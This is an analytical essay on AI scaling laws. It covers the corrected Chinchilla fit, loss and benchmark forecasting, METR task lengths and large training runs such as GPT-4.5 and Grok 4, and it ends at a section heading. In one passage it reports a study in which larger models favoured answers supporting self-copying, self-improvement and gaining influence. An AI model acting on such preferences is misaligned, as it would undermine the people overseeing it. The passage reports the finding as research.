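*Chinchilla Scaling*, by researchers at Epoch AI, explained the mismatch. The researchers recovered 240 usable training runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each run's model size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss, to within about 0.01, from the dot's colour. They then refitted the formula and found two faults in the original constants. The original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Its fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the runs' errors instead of summing them, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. Early stopping also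 explains why the original error bars were so narrow. Justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and the team had probably done fewer than 500.

The corrected formula is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

At 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the training compute of Chinchilla and Gopher, the best split is 74 billion parameters and 1.36 trillion tokens. The size term is 0.080 nats and the data term 0.076, so the reducible loss is 0.156 and the total loss 1.973. At 6 × 10^26 FLOP, about twice the compute of a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, the best split is 2.5 trillion parameters and 39 trillion tokens. The terms shrink to 0.023 and 0.022, which lowers the reducible loss to 0.046 and the total loss to 1.863.

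| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Whole loss | Whole loss if there were no floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^18 | 0.2 billion | 5 billion | 1.216 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| 6 × 10^21 | 7 billion | 144 billion | 0.355 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| 6 × 10^23 | 74 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.156 | 1.97 | 1.74 |
| 6 × 10^24 | 240 billion | 4.2 trillion | 0.104 | 1.92 | 1.56 |
| 6 × 10^25 | 780 billion | 13 trillion | 0.069 | 1.89 | 1.39 |
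| 6 × 10^26 | 2.5 trillion | 39 trillion | 0.046 | 1.86 | 1.25 |

With the corrected constants, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by about 34%, compared with 30% under the original constants. The corrected floor is higher, though, so less reducible loss remains. At 6 × 10^26 FLOP, the original constants give a reducible loss of 0.077 and a total loss of 1.77. The corrected constants give a total loss 0.09 nats higher, and that difference is twice their entire reducible loss.

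The choice of constants also changes how a developer would plan a very large run. With 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly what a million chips would provide in 90 days, a developer using the original constants would train a model with 2 trillion parameters on 250 trillion tokens of text. Using the corrected constants, the developer would train a model with 6 trillion parameters on 87 trillion tokens. Both sets of constants come largely from the same few hundred small runs.

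### What happens without a floor

The last column of the table shows the losses an analyst would predict by leaving out the irreducible loss and assuming that the whole loss follows a pure power law. These predictions lie on a straight line, on logarithmic axes, through the losses in the first two rows. The line has an exponent of 0.048, whereas the reducible loss behind these numbers has an exponent of 0.178.

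Fitting a pure power law gives too low an exponent because the irreducible loss doesn't shrink. When compute grows a thousandfold, from the first row to the second, the reducible loss falls by 71%, but the total loss falls by only 28% because it includes a constant 1.82 nats. Treating the total as reducible therefore makes compute seem to have little effect. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed the literature and found that nearly all studies that fit a pure power law get an exponent of about 0.05. With the irreducible loss included, the original Chinchilla constants give about 0.154. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving it out can easily more than halve the exponents for model size and data.

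The same omission makes forecasts for large runs too optimistic. The straight line gives a loss of 1.74 nats at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, already below the floor of 1.82, and 1.25 nats at 6 × 10^26 FLOP. An analyst who expected 1.25 and measured 1.86 would think scaling had stopped working, even though the result matched the corrected curve exactly.

The corrected constants also show how sharply the whole loss bends on a logarithmic plot. Its slope at any point is:

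slope = −γ(L − E)/L, where γ = αβ/(α + β) = 0.178

As compute rises from 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, the reducible loss falls from 40% to 2.4% of the total loss. The plot's slope changes from −0.071 to −0.004, so it looks almost flat at the larger scale.

### Forecasts and larger runs

OpenAI published the best-known forecast in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to the final losses of models that used the same training method as GPT-4 but at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It then predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI says it made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and that the prediction was highly accurate.

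If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, the smaller models used to fit the formula took no more than about 2 × 10^21 each. GPT-4's compute was also more than 20 times the level by which Kaplan and colleagues expected their formula to fail. This is strong evidence that a well-run developer can forecast the loss of a run that uses 10,000 times as much compute as the fitted models. But it is only one run, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the code on which loss was measured is private. Loss on code may also behave differently from loss on ordinary text.

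Microsoft AI's 2026 technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes in more detail how a developer uses such forecasts. The company designed a "ladder" of mixture-of-experts models that share one basic design and range from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters. To test a proposed change, engineers train models of several sizes with it, keeping the number of tokens per active parameter constant. They compare the results with a curve of the form L = AC^−α + E, fitted to the existing design. This shows how much more compute the existing design would need to reach the same loss, and whether the advantage lasts as models grow. According to the company, the apparent benefits of new designs and new data often shrink with scale.

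The final model, MAI-Base-1, has 35 billion active parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The test models in one comparison of designs had at most 2.6 billion active parameters. At 100 tokens per active parameter, which is typical of such tests, the largest would have taken about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1,500 times less than the final run. The final run also used more than 800 tokens per active parameter, so Microsoft AI was extrapolating to much longer training as well as a larger model. The loss spiked several times early on but recovered without intervention, and the run finished normally. This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's because Microsoft AI's account of pretraining includes no forecast to compare with the final loss.

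Microsoft AI reported a case in which small models failed to predict which training data would work better in a larger run. Engineers working on an earlier generation of its models compared a code-heavy mixture of training data with one heavy in science and mathematics. In small models, the science-heavy mixture gave a lower loss on science text, as they expected. They then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy model led at first, but the code-heavy model overtook it midway and finished with a lower loss, even on science text. The engineers suspect the cause was two sources that made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and only 0.3% of the other. Both sources contained good material but had many near-duplicates and little variety, so they may have helped small models more than large ones. A scaling law applies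 only to the training recipe it was fitted to, and the loss curves of two recipes can cross outside the range that a team has tested.

At the largest scales, a forecast can be within 1% of the actual loss and still be of little use for estimating how much a larger run has gained. At 6 × 10^26 FLOP, the corrected curve is so flat that lowering the loss by another 0.01 nats would take four times the compute. An error of 1% in the total loss equals about 40% of the reducible loss at that point.

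### Weak points in the fits

A good fit typically has an error of about 1%. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted the Chinchilla formula to 117 runs on computer code, with an average error of 1.03%. With Farseer, a rival formula from *Predictable Scale* (2025), the error fell to 0.82%. In the Chinchilla formula, extra text reduces the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model, whereas in Farseer the effect depends on size. *Predictable Scale* reports that Farseer fits the measured losses better and extrapolates better.

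The two formulas predict almost the same loss for the runs that researchers have done, but they give different floors. On code, the Chinchilla formula gives a floor of about 0.22 nats, while Farseer gives zero. *Scaling Laws for Code* suggests that there may be no ceiling on performance. But the floor can't be zero, since code, like other text, is partly unpredictable. Small runs probably contain little information about the floor. Even within the Chinchilla formula, Epoch AI's researchers put the standard error of the floor, E, at 0.03 nats, about two thirds of the reducible loss that the corrected curve leaves at 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

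Studies also disagree on whether D and N should grow equally with compute. The constants in *Scaling Laws for Code* imply that, for code, D should grow as C^0.62 and N as C^0.38. Hoffmann and colleagues had applied their own method to code and found that the two should grow roughly equally.

Other researchers often can't check published laws. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling, of which 45 gave a quantified law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 released their measurements or models. Most of the papers that reported how many data points they used had fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a law can be extrapolated beyond its data.

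Poor tuning can hide a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. They varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size before picking the best. With 4 combinations they saw no law, and with 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64 they could see the law, but its forecasts for larger models were poor and became accurate only with 256.

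Small models need so much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Too little tuning can bias a forecast as well as make it noisier. If a team tunes all its models equally little, the smallest will fall furthest short of their best loss, so the curve will look steeper than it is and the forecast for a large run will be too optimistic. Lourie and colleagues conclude that scaling laws do exist in very small models, but that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors. They recommend using small experiments mainly to learn which designs improve with scale, and less to predict an exact loss.

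### Why the loss might follow a power law

If researchers knew why the loss follows a power law, they could say where it should stop doing so. The most popular explanation is that the power law comes from the data. Some words, facts and skills are very common in text, many more are rare, and their frequencies roughly follow a power law. If a model learns the most common patterns first, each increase in size or training adds patterns that come up less often, and the loss falls as a power law. Researchers have worked this out mathematically only for simpler models. Under this explanation, the loss should stop following a power law if the frequencies of the rarest patterns stop following one.

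Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data need to contain a power law for the loss to follow one. They built a random network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links, and generated sequences by moving from each point to a random neighbour. Neither the network nor the sequences contained power laws. When small transformers learned to predict the next point, their loss still followed a power law in both model size and amount of data. The power law fitted much better than an exponential curve, which would level off sooner. A power law in the data is therefore not necessary, though it may still affect the exponents in real language. When the researchers trained models on progressively simpler imitations of language, the exponent for model size changed steadily while the one for data stayed near 0.5.

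Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, attributes the law mainly to the design of language models and derives it from three sources of error:

- **Width** is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token inside each layer. A model has to represent far more features than it has such numbers, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. This error falls in proportion to 1/width.
- **Depth** is the number of layers. Liu finds that most layers do similar work and reduce error by averaging, so this error falls as 1/depth.
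- **Training time** matters because of softmax, the step that turns a model's scores into probabilities. When only a few tokens are plausible, the corrections shrink as the model improves, and the error falls as one over the cube root of training time.

The number of parameters, N, grows as width squared times depth. If width and depth grow together, N grows as the cube of width, so the first two errors both fall as N^−1/3. In ordinary training, time is proportional to the number of tokens, D, so the third error falls as D^−1/3. With the best split of compute, C, between parameters and tokens, the reducible loss then falls as C^−1/6. That exponent, 0.167, is close to the 0.178 from the corrected Chinchilla constants.

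Liu concludes that all three errors keep shrinking at every finite scale, so the theory predicts no break in the trend, assuming the training data stay good and varied enough. The agreement with measured exponents is impressive, but much of it comes from the same reconstructed Chinchilla runs that Epoch AI used, so it provides no new evidence about models a thousand times larger. The theory also ties the exponents to today's model designs. Liu thinks that with a different design, reducible loss could at best fall as C^−1/2, a 68% reduction with each tenfold increase in compute.

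Of this work, only the 2020 paper predicted a specific break, at its crossing point. That prediction depended on a way of dividing compute between model size and training data that developers have since abandoned.

### How far outsiders can check

No theory settles whether the loss curve holds for larger runs, so the case for it rests on measurements, and public ones become scarce at around 10^25 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues' data reach 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. MAI-Base-1, at about 6 × 10^24, has a published loss curve but no published forecast. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25, has both a forecast and a result, but only for its loss on private code.

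Outsiders can also measure the loss of any model whose weights are public. Microsoft AI did this for four models from other developers, using text kept out of its own training data. On computer code, the losses ranged from 0.259 bits per byte for Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, to 0.240 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters. Such comparisons can rank models but can't test a scaling law, because the developers used different data and methods. The gap between two models also depends on the kind of text. MAI-Base-1's loss was lower than that of an earlier 23-billion-parameter Microsoft model by 1.7% on code and 3.8% on science.

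A 90-day run on a million chips would use about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP, or about 150 times GPT-4's compute. That is a shorter extrapolation than the factor of 10,000 that OpenAI reported, so the lack of public data at that scale is not in itself a reason to expect the curve to fail. The loss floor, E, is a greater source of uncertainty. At that scale, the corrected formula leaves a reducible loss of only 0.034 nats, about the same as the standard error of E.

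## Whether lower loss becomes greater ability

Developers most want to know what a model will be able to do, which they can't learn from even a perfect forecast of its loss. Researchers usually predict the loss from the compute, then predict a test score from the loss. The loss has been fairly predictable so far, but test scores are much less so. For the newest models, outsiders often have neither a hard enough test nor a compute figure to compare with the score.

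### From compute to a test score

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, used the two steps to forecast scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on academic subjects from law to physics. They trained small models with different amounts of compute, measured each model's loss on the test's answers, and fitted a power law relating loss to compute. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating accuracy to that loss. The second curve doesn't involve compute, so they could check it on public models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3, whose accuracy it predicted reliably.

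The curve is S-shaped because a multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model ranks first. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and a wrong one 30%. It scores zero on that question. A larger model that gives the right answer 35%, and every other option less, scores a full point, though the loss on that answer has fallen only from 1.61 to 1.05 nats. Raising the probability to 90% would lower the loss again but leave the score unchanged. Across a whole test, the score stays flat while the right answers rank below wrong ones, rises as they move into first place, and levels off once most are there. If the questions are about equally hard, many right answers move into first place at nearly the same point, and the rise looks sudden.

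An imaginary test with four options per question shows the effect. Suppose that its score depends on the loss L as follows:

score = 25% + 75% / (1 + e^((L − 2.05)/0.04))

The 25% is what a model would get by guessing. With losses from the corrected Chinchilla formula, the scores are:

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss (nats) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^20 | 2.352 | 25% |
| 6 × 10^21 | 2.172 | 28% |
| 6 × 10^22 | 2.053 | 61% |
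| 6 × 10^23 | 1.973 | 90% |
| 6 × 10^24 | 1.921 | 97% |
| 6 × 10^25 | 1.886 | 99% |

Loss falls most in the first step, but the score rises by only 3 points, compared with 33 in the next step. Someone who saw only the first two rows would conclude that scale doesn't help on this test, and someone who saw only the last two would conclude that it had stopped helping, even though the loss follows the same curve throughout.

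Some real tests have the same flat start. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP scored little or no better than guessing, and some did worse because they misunderstood the question format. Above that level, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports a gain of about 17 points per tenfold increase on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, though scores varied much more around the trend. On both tests, newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute, so some of the apparent gain from compute may come from better methods.

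### Small errors over many steps

Tasks with many steps magnify small gains in reliability. If a model completes each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, and one failure ruins the task, it completes an n-step task with probability p^n.

| Success on each step (p) | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Number of steps with even odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
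| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 693 |

The same improvement takes a model from fairly good to nearly perfect on the 10-step task, but from almost certain failure to success nine times in ten on the 100-step task. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* makes this argument with a 1,000-step task, which it compares to chip manufacturing, where a tiny fault rate at each stage can ruin most of the output. Raising reliability per step from 99.9% to 99.99% lifts the success rate from 36.8% to about 90%, which can make a test that looked impossible look solved.

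The last column matters most for the value of larger clusters. When errors are rare, the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without an error is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so cutting the error rate tenfold makes the feasible task ten times longer. Because task length has no ceiling, it could keep growing as accuracy per step approaches 100%, even if loss barely fell.

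The example is too simple in two ways, which have opposite effects. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than p^n. But mistakes may also cluster, as a reader's comment on the Interconnects essay suggests. A model that lacks one ability fails every task that needs it, however reliable it is on the other steps. The arithmetic also doesn't show how much compute it takes to raise p from 0.99 to 0.999. If errors fell only in proportion to the reducible loss, the corrected Chinchilla constants imply that this would take about 400,000 times the compute.

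### When forecasts of scores fail

The finding that tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases, which supports Hooker's doubts about forecasting, comes from a re-analysis of older results. Lourie and colleagues took 46 tasks on which another team had tested its models, and plotted performance on each against the loss. They looked for a close fit to a simple formula, such as the one that the other team had used:

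error rate = ε − k e^(−γL)

Here L is the loss, ε is the error rate of a very poor model, and k and γ are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks improved smoothly enough to count as predictable. As the loss fell, performance on the other 28 got worse, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or suddenly jumped.

That 39% is the share of tasks on which larger models' performance could be forecast from smaller ones, not the share on which larger models do better. The remaining tasks include both those on which performance jumps suddenly with scale and those on which it gets worse. Scale helps a great deal on the first kind, even though the jump can't be predicted from small models. The second kind is the real problem for a buyer of chips.

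Lourie and colleagues also found that a trend can reverse when researchers measure the loss on different text. They compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss when the loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did better when it was measured on computer code. On HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a passage, the two sets of models followed the same curve with one choice of text and very different curves with the other. This is probably because C4 contains little code, so a model trained on it can be good at English and still have a high loss on code. The effect is a serious problem for anyone using the loss to choose between datasets, but less so for a developer who enlarges a run and keeps the data the same.

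The details of the experiment matter too. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second project, which had trained models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Three of the ten gave clearly different trends there:

- On CommonsenseQA, performance changed direction in the first project but followed a clean law in the second. The first project had offered fewer answer choices.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project's models showed no trend because their losses were too close together. The trend appeared over the first project's wider range.
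- On MMLU, performance improved in both projects, but the noise and the shape of the curve differed greatly.

Held and colleagues think choices like these cause most of the disagreement about whether scores are predictable, and they tested this on MMLU. In the usual format, where the model picks a letter, scale explained only 28% of the variation in the loss, and the best accuracy was 82.0%. When the model had to continue the text with the answer itself, scale explained 68%, but the best accuracy fell to 57.7%. In a third format, which scores the letter and the full answer together, scale explained 61% and the best accuracy was 81.3%. So part of the unpredictability came from how researchers posed the questions.

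That is a good answer for MMLU, and Held and colleagues report that the same approach works on several other tests. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may solve the problem, and that their two sources of data may share some unknown bias. But researchers can choose the format carefully only for a test they already know well. A company deciding whether to build a larger cluster wants to know about abilities that its current models lack, and it has no scores for those abilities to use in fitting the second step.

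### Different trends behind one average

A fall in the average loss can also hide uneven progress. Held and colleagues trained 255 models to measure this, 85 on each of three collections of text, with 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP per model. They compared the error on one kind of text with the error on a baseline:

G = E₁/E₀ = γF^Δβ

E₁ is the error on the text of interest, E₀ is the error on the baseline and F is compute. The constant γ gives the initial gap, and Δβ shows how the gap changes as compute grows. The gap closes if Δβ is negative and widens if Δβ is positive, even though both errors may be falling.

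On MMLU, the gap between humanities questions and science and mathematics questions narrowed as compute increased. For models trained on the Nemotron-CC dataset, loss fell from 2.45 at 10^18 FLOP to 1.56 at 10^20 on science and mathematics, and from 3.16 to about 1.61 on humanities. With CommonPile, which includes many academic and legal documents, humanities started 29% behind science and mathematics and ended within 5%. With DCLM, a collection of filtered web pages, humanities were still 12% behind at the end.

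The models got better at predicting all regional varieties of written English, but at different rates. Each tenfold increase in compute narrowed the gap between Canadian and American English by 0.3 to 0.5% and widened the gap between Sri Lankan and American English by 0.5 to 0.9%. Among models trained on CommonPile, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a point of each other, but by 10^20 FLOP Singaporean English was about 2% behind American English and Nigerian English about 5%. Varieties with more English speakers online improved faster. Held and colleagues also found that increasing model size changed these gaps, whereas training a model of fixed size on more text improved all the varieties together.

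The third comparison used questions about risky behaviour by AI. As compute grew, the models assigned more probability to answers that favoured improving themselves, copying themselves or gaining influence. The probability of answers that favoured scheming or resisting correction stayed about the same or fell.

The differences are real but mostly small. If the worst trend for Sri Lankan English held from 10^20 to 10^27 FLOP, the gap would widen by only about 6%. That is a long extrapolation, and Held and colleagues note that nobody has properly studied how the loss on a variety of English relates to a model's usefulness to that variety's speakers. Still, their results rule out using a single average to predict how every ability will grow.

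### Rare skills and the choice of data

The loss gives every token the same weight, so a skill's effect on the average depends on how often text requires it. If one token in a million depended on advanced mathematics, and learning the mathematics cut the loss on those tokens by 4 nats, the average loss would fall by only 0.000004 nats, which is far too little to notice.

This hardly matters while models are weak, because learning to predict web pages better then improves grammar, general knowledge and simple arithmetic together. A stronger model has already learned most of what is common. Much of what remains is gossip, forum slang and the habits of individual writers, so lowering the loss on ordinary web pages further mostly makes the model better at predicting those. It should still improve at mathematics, but by less and less for each additional unit of compute.

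Developers can make a rare skill easier to learn by training on more text that requires it. If one token in a thousand depended on the mathematics, learning it would lower the average loss by 0.004 nats, and a model would learn it much earlier in training and at a smaller size. The corrected Chinchilla curve leaves a reducible loss of only 0.046 nats at 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Text that people find hard may also be easy to predict. A mathematics textbook is often more predictable than a stranger's blog, because few continuations make sense once a model can follow the argument.

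This would explain much of Hooker's evidence that small recent models beat large older ones, since developers now choose text much closer to the skills that tests measure. It also gives a reason to expect that a larger cluster will add little ability if it trains on the same web pages, and more if it trains on well-chosen text.

The evidence on this is mixed. The results for regional English fit the argument, because varieties with more speakers online improved faster. The MMLU results fit it less well, because larger models caught up in the humanities even though the web collections they were trained on contain little good legal or philosophical writing. Adding more of the desired text isn't always enough either, since Microsoft AI's science-heavy mixture performed worse than a code-heavy one even on science. For the most advanced skills, such as proving new theorems, little natural text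 exists, so developers have to pay specialists to write examples or get models to generate them.

### Compute and ability in the leading models

A single test can't measure progress for long. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which means the best models score so close to full marks that the test can't separate them. In the imaginary test above, the last tenfold increase in compute moved the score by only 2 points.

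The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by combining many tests into one scale. For each test, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against index value. Models that have taken several of the same tests link the easy tests to the hard ones, so the scale can still measure progress after the easy tests saturate. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) revised the statistics behind the index to give better-justified margins of error. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the older type of model. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the record was 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend.

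The other widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how this task length depends on training compute alone. They compared large and small models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family share nearly the same methods. They measured task length directly for the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred it from other tests for the Qwen models. Task length grew as compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplied task length by about 2.8. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups compared, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of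 compute.

The points levelled off at the top, which may indicate diminishing returns. The levelling may be partly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, so the ratio of model size to data changed from one model to the next. Adjusting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%, but a slightly curved line fitted even better. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard two model families as decisive evidence.

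Their slope is much lower than a simple comparison over time would suggest. Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's research compute and the task length of its models grew at nearly the same rate, which would imply that ten times the compute makes tasks ten times as long possible. But that comparison includes the effect of better methods, which Epoch AI describes as shifting the whole curve so that a model needs less compute to reach a given ability. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, got a factor of 3.2 from GPT models alone. That is close to 2.8, but it rests on four models, which also differed in their methods.

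Even at the lower slope, a power of 0.454, task length grows faster with compute than the loss curve alone would suggest. Tasks ten times as long take about 160 times the compute, while cutting the reducible loss tenfold takes about 400,000 times. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different models, but it suggests that the errors that ruin long tasks become rarer much faster than prediction errors in general, or that larger models are better at recovering from their errors.

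There appears to be no published estimate of how the Capabilities Index rises with training compute in the 2026 models. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's task length. On that conversion, a tenfold larger run would add about 7.5 points, or around half a year of progress at the pace since 2024. This estimate is rough because it applies a slope from small open models to much stronger ones.

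METR's latest results are harder to explain by growth in compute. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with tasks that take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that task length now doubles every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person a working week. At that rate, task length grows about tenfold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the slope from Whitfill and colleagues accounts for only a doubling of task length. Either the slope is much steeper for current models, perhaps because of reinforcement learning, or most of the recent gain came from something other than larger training runs.

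Performance on long tasks with checkable answers may also be a poor guide to performance on other work. Models did much worse on the tasks in METR's update that call for judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

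*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at 80% reliability, the task lengths implied by index scores were 33 times what OpenAI found in its own research work and 41 times what Google found internally. This is a strong objection to treating a work week on METR's tasks as a work week in an office, but a weaker one to the slope, because a measure that is too high by the same factor for every model can still show correctly how much ten times the compute adds. However, Naam also finds that the gap is growing, so the measured gains may overstate the real ones.

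Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any current measure could give a meaningful slope. Nobody has shown that one point on a test or an index is always the same amount of ability, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says its index is linear in theory, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but that other things people care about need not increase linearly with it. If Lewis is right, these measures can show which of two models is better but not whether the return on compute is shrinking. An overall score also hides differences between a model's strengths. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall but 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

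Better tests would not fill the gaps in the data on training compute. Estimates are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, and the largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A plot of ability against compute therefore has to leave out most of the models that would show whether the slope has changed.

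## What the largest training runs have shown

Developers rarely publish how many chips a large run used, how long it lasted or how much compute it took. Outsiders estimate these figures from leaks, costs and the size of the site. The table lists the runs that matter most to the argument about scaling, with GPT-4 as the starting point. A dash means there is no usable public figure.

| Model | Date | Chips | Duration | Compute (FLOP) | Basis of the compute figure |
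|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 25,000 A100s | 90–100 days | 2.1 × 10^25 | Secondhand reports about the hardware |
| GPT-4.5 (Orion) | February 2025 | – | – | About 2 × 10^26 | Outsiders' guess of ten times GPT-4 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | About 100,000 H100s | – | Roughly 3 × 10^26 | What those chips would do in an assumed 90 days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Up to 200,000 GPUs | – | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
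| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Google TPUs, number unknown | – | – | – |
| Spud (base model of GPT-5.6) | 2026 | – | – | About 10^26 | Microsoft's comparison with its own model |
| Claude Mythos and Fable | 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | More than 100,000 GPUs | – | – | – |
| MAI-Base-2 | October 2026 | 16,000 GB200s | 38 days | 2.4 × 10^25 | Microsoft's parameter and token counts |

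### Orion and the talk of a wall

Orion made many people in the industry doubt scaling. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from late 2024, collects what anonymous employees told reporters. A quarter of the way through its training, Orion was about as good as GPT-4. It kept improving, but its final lead over GPT-4 was far smaller than GPT-4's lead over GPT-3. Google staff described disappointing results from the next Gemini, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus fell behind schedule. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "there is no wall". Amodei said he saw no evidence of levelling off, but that progress could stop at any time.

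OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. *GPT 4.5*, the online note that gives these prices, calls the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and regarded this as "a big disaster".

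This is poor evidence that scaling has stopped working, because the step in compute was much smaller than earlier ones. GPT-4 used roughly 70 times the compute of GPT-3, and GPT-4.5 perhaps ten times that of GPT-4. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, a 70-fold increase cuts the reducible loss by 53% and a tenfold increase by 34%, so the predicted improvement was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4.5 also competed with smaller models that had benefited from two more years of post-training work than the original GPT-4.

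OpenAI's figures, published 21 months later, suggest that GPT-4.5's pretraining had worked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them as showing that GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a much later model. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and had barely improved on its loss. Since GPT-4.5's loss had fallen, its failure as a product does not count against the scaling law, though it is a problem for anyone who has to recover the cost of a cluster.

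The larger run also needed new software. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the company couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same stack as GPT-4 and had to change how it managed the state of the run.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, made the biggest bet on size in 2025. It trained Grok 3 on Colossus, a site in Memphis that opened with about 100,000 H100s and soon doubled in size. xAI released Grok 4 in July and said it had used Colossus, by then a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, to run reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining.

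Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 24 times as much as GPT-4's. At 40% utilisation, that would take 145 days on 100,000 H100s, or 72 days on 200,000. As a rough check, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the run's cost at around $500 million. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would buy 250 million H100-hours, or about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the same utilisation. Some people have suggested that xAI reached 10^27 FLOP, but Transformer calls that claim dubious and notes that other estimates are closer to 10^26.

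Despite this compute, reviewers didn't judge Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Grok 4 is the best example for those who think that more compute improves models little. But the companies used different data and methods, so comparing their models can't show how good a smaller Grok would have been with the same methods. Comparing Grok 4 with Grok 3 doesn't test larger pretraining either, since their base models had the same number of parameters and xAI emphasized reinforcement learning.

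### Smaller runs and better models

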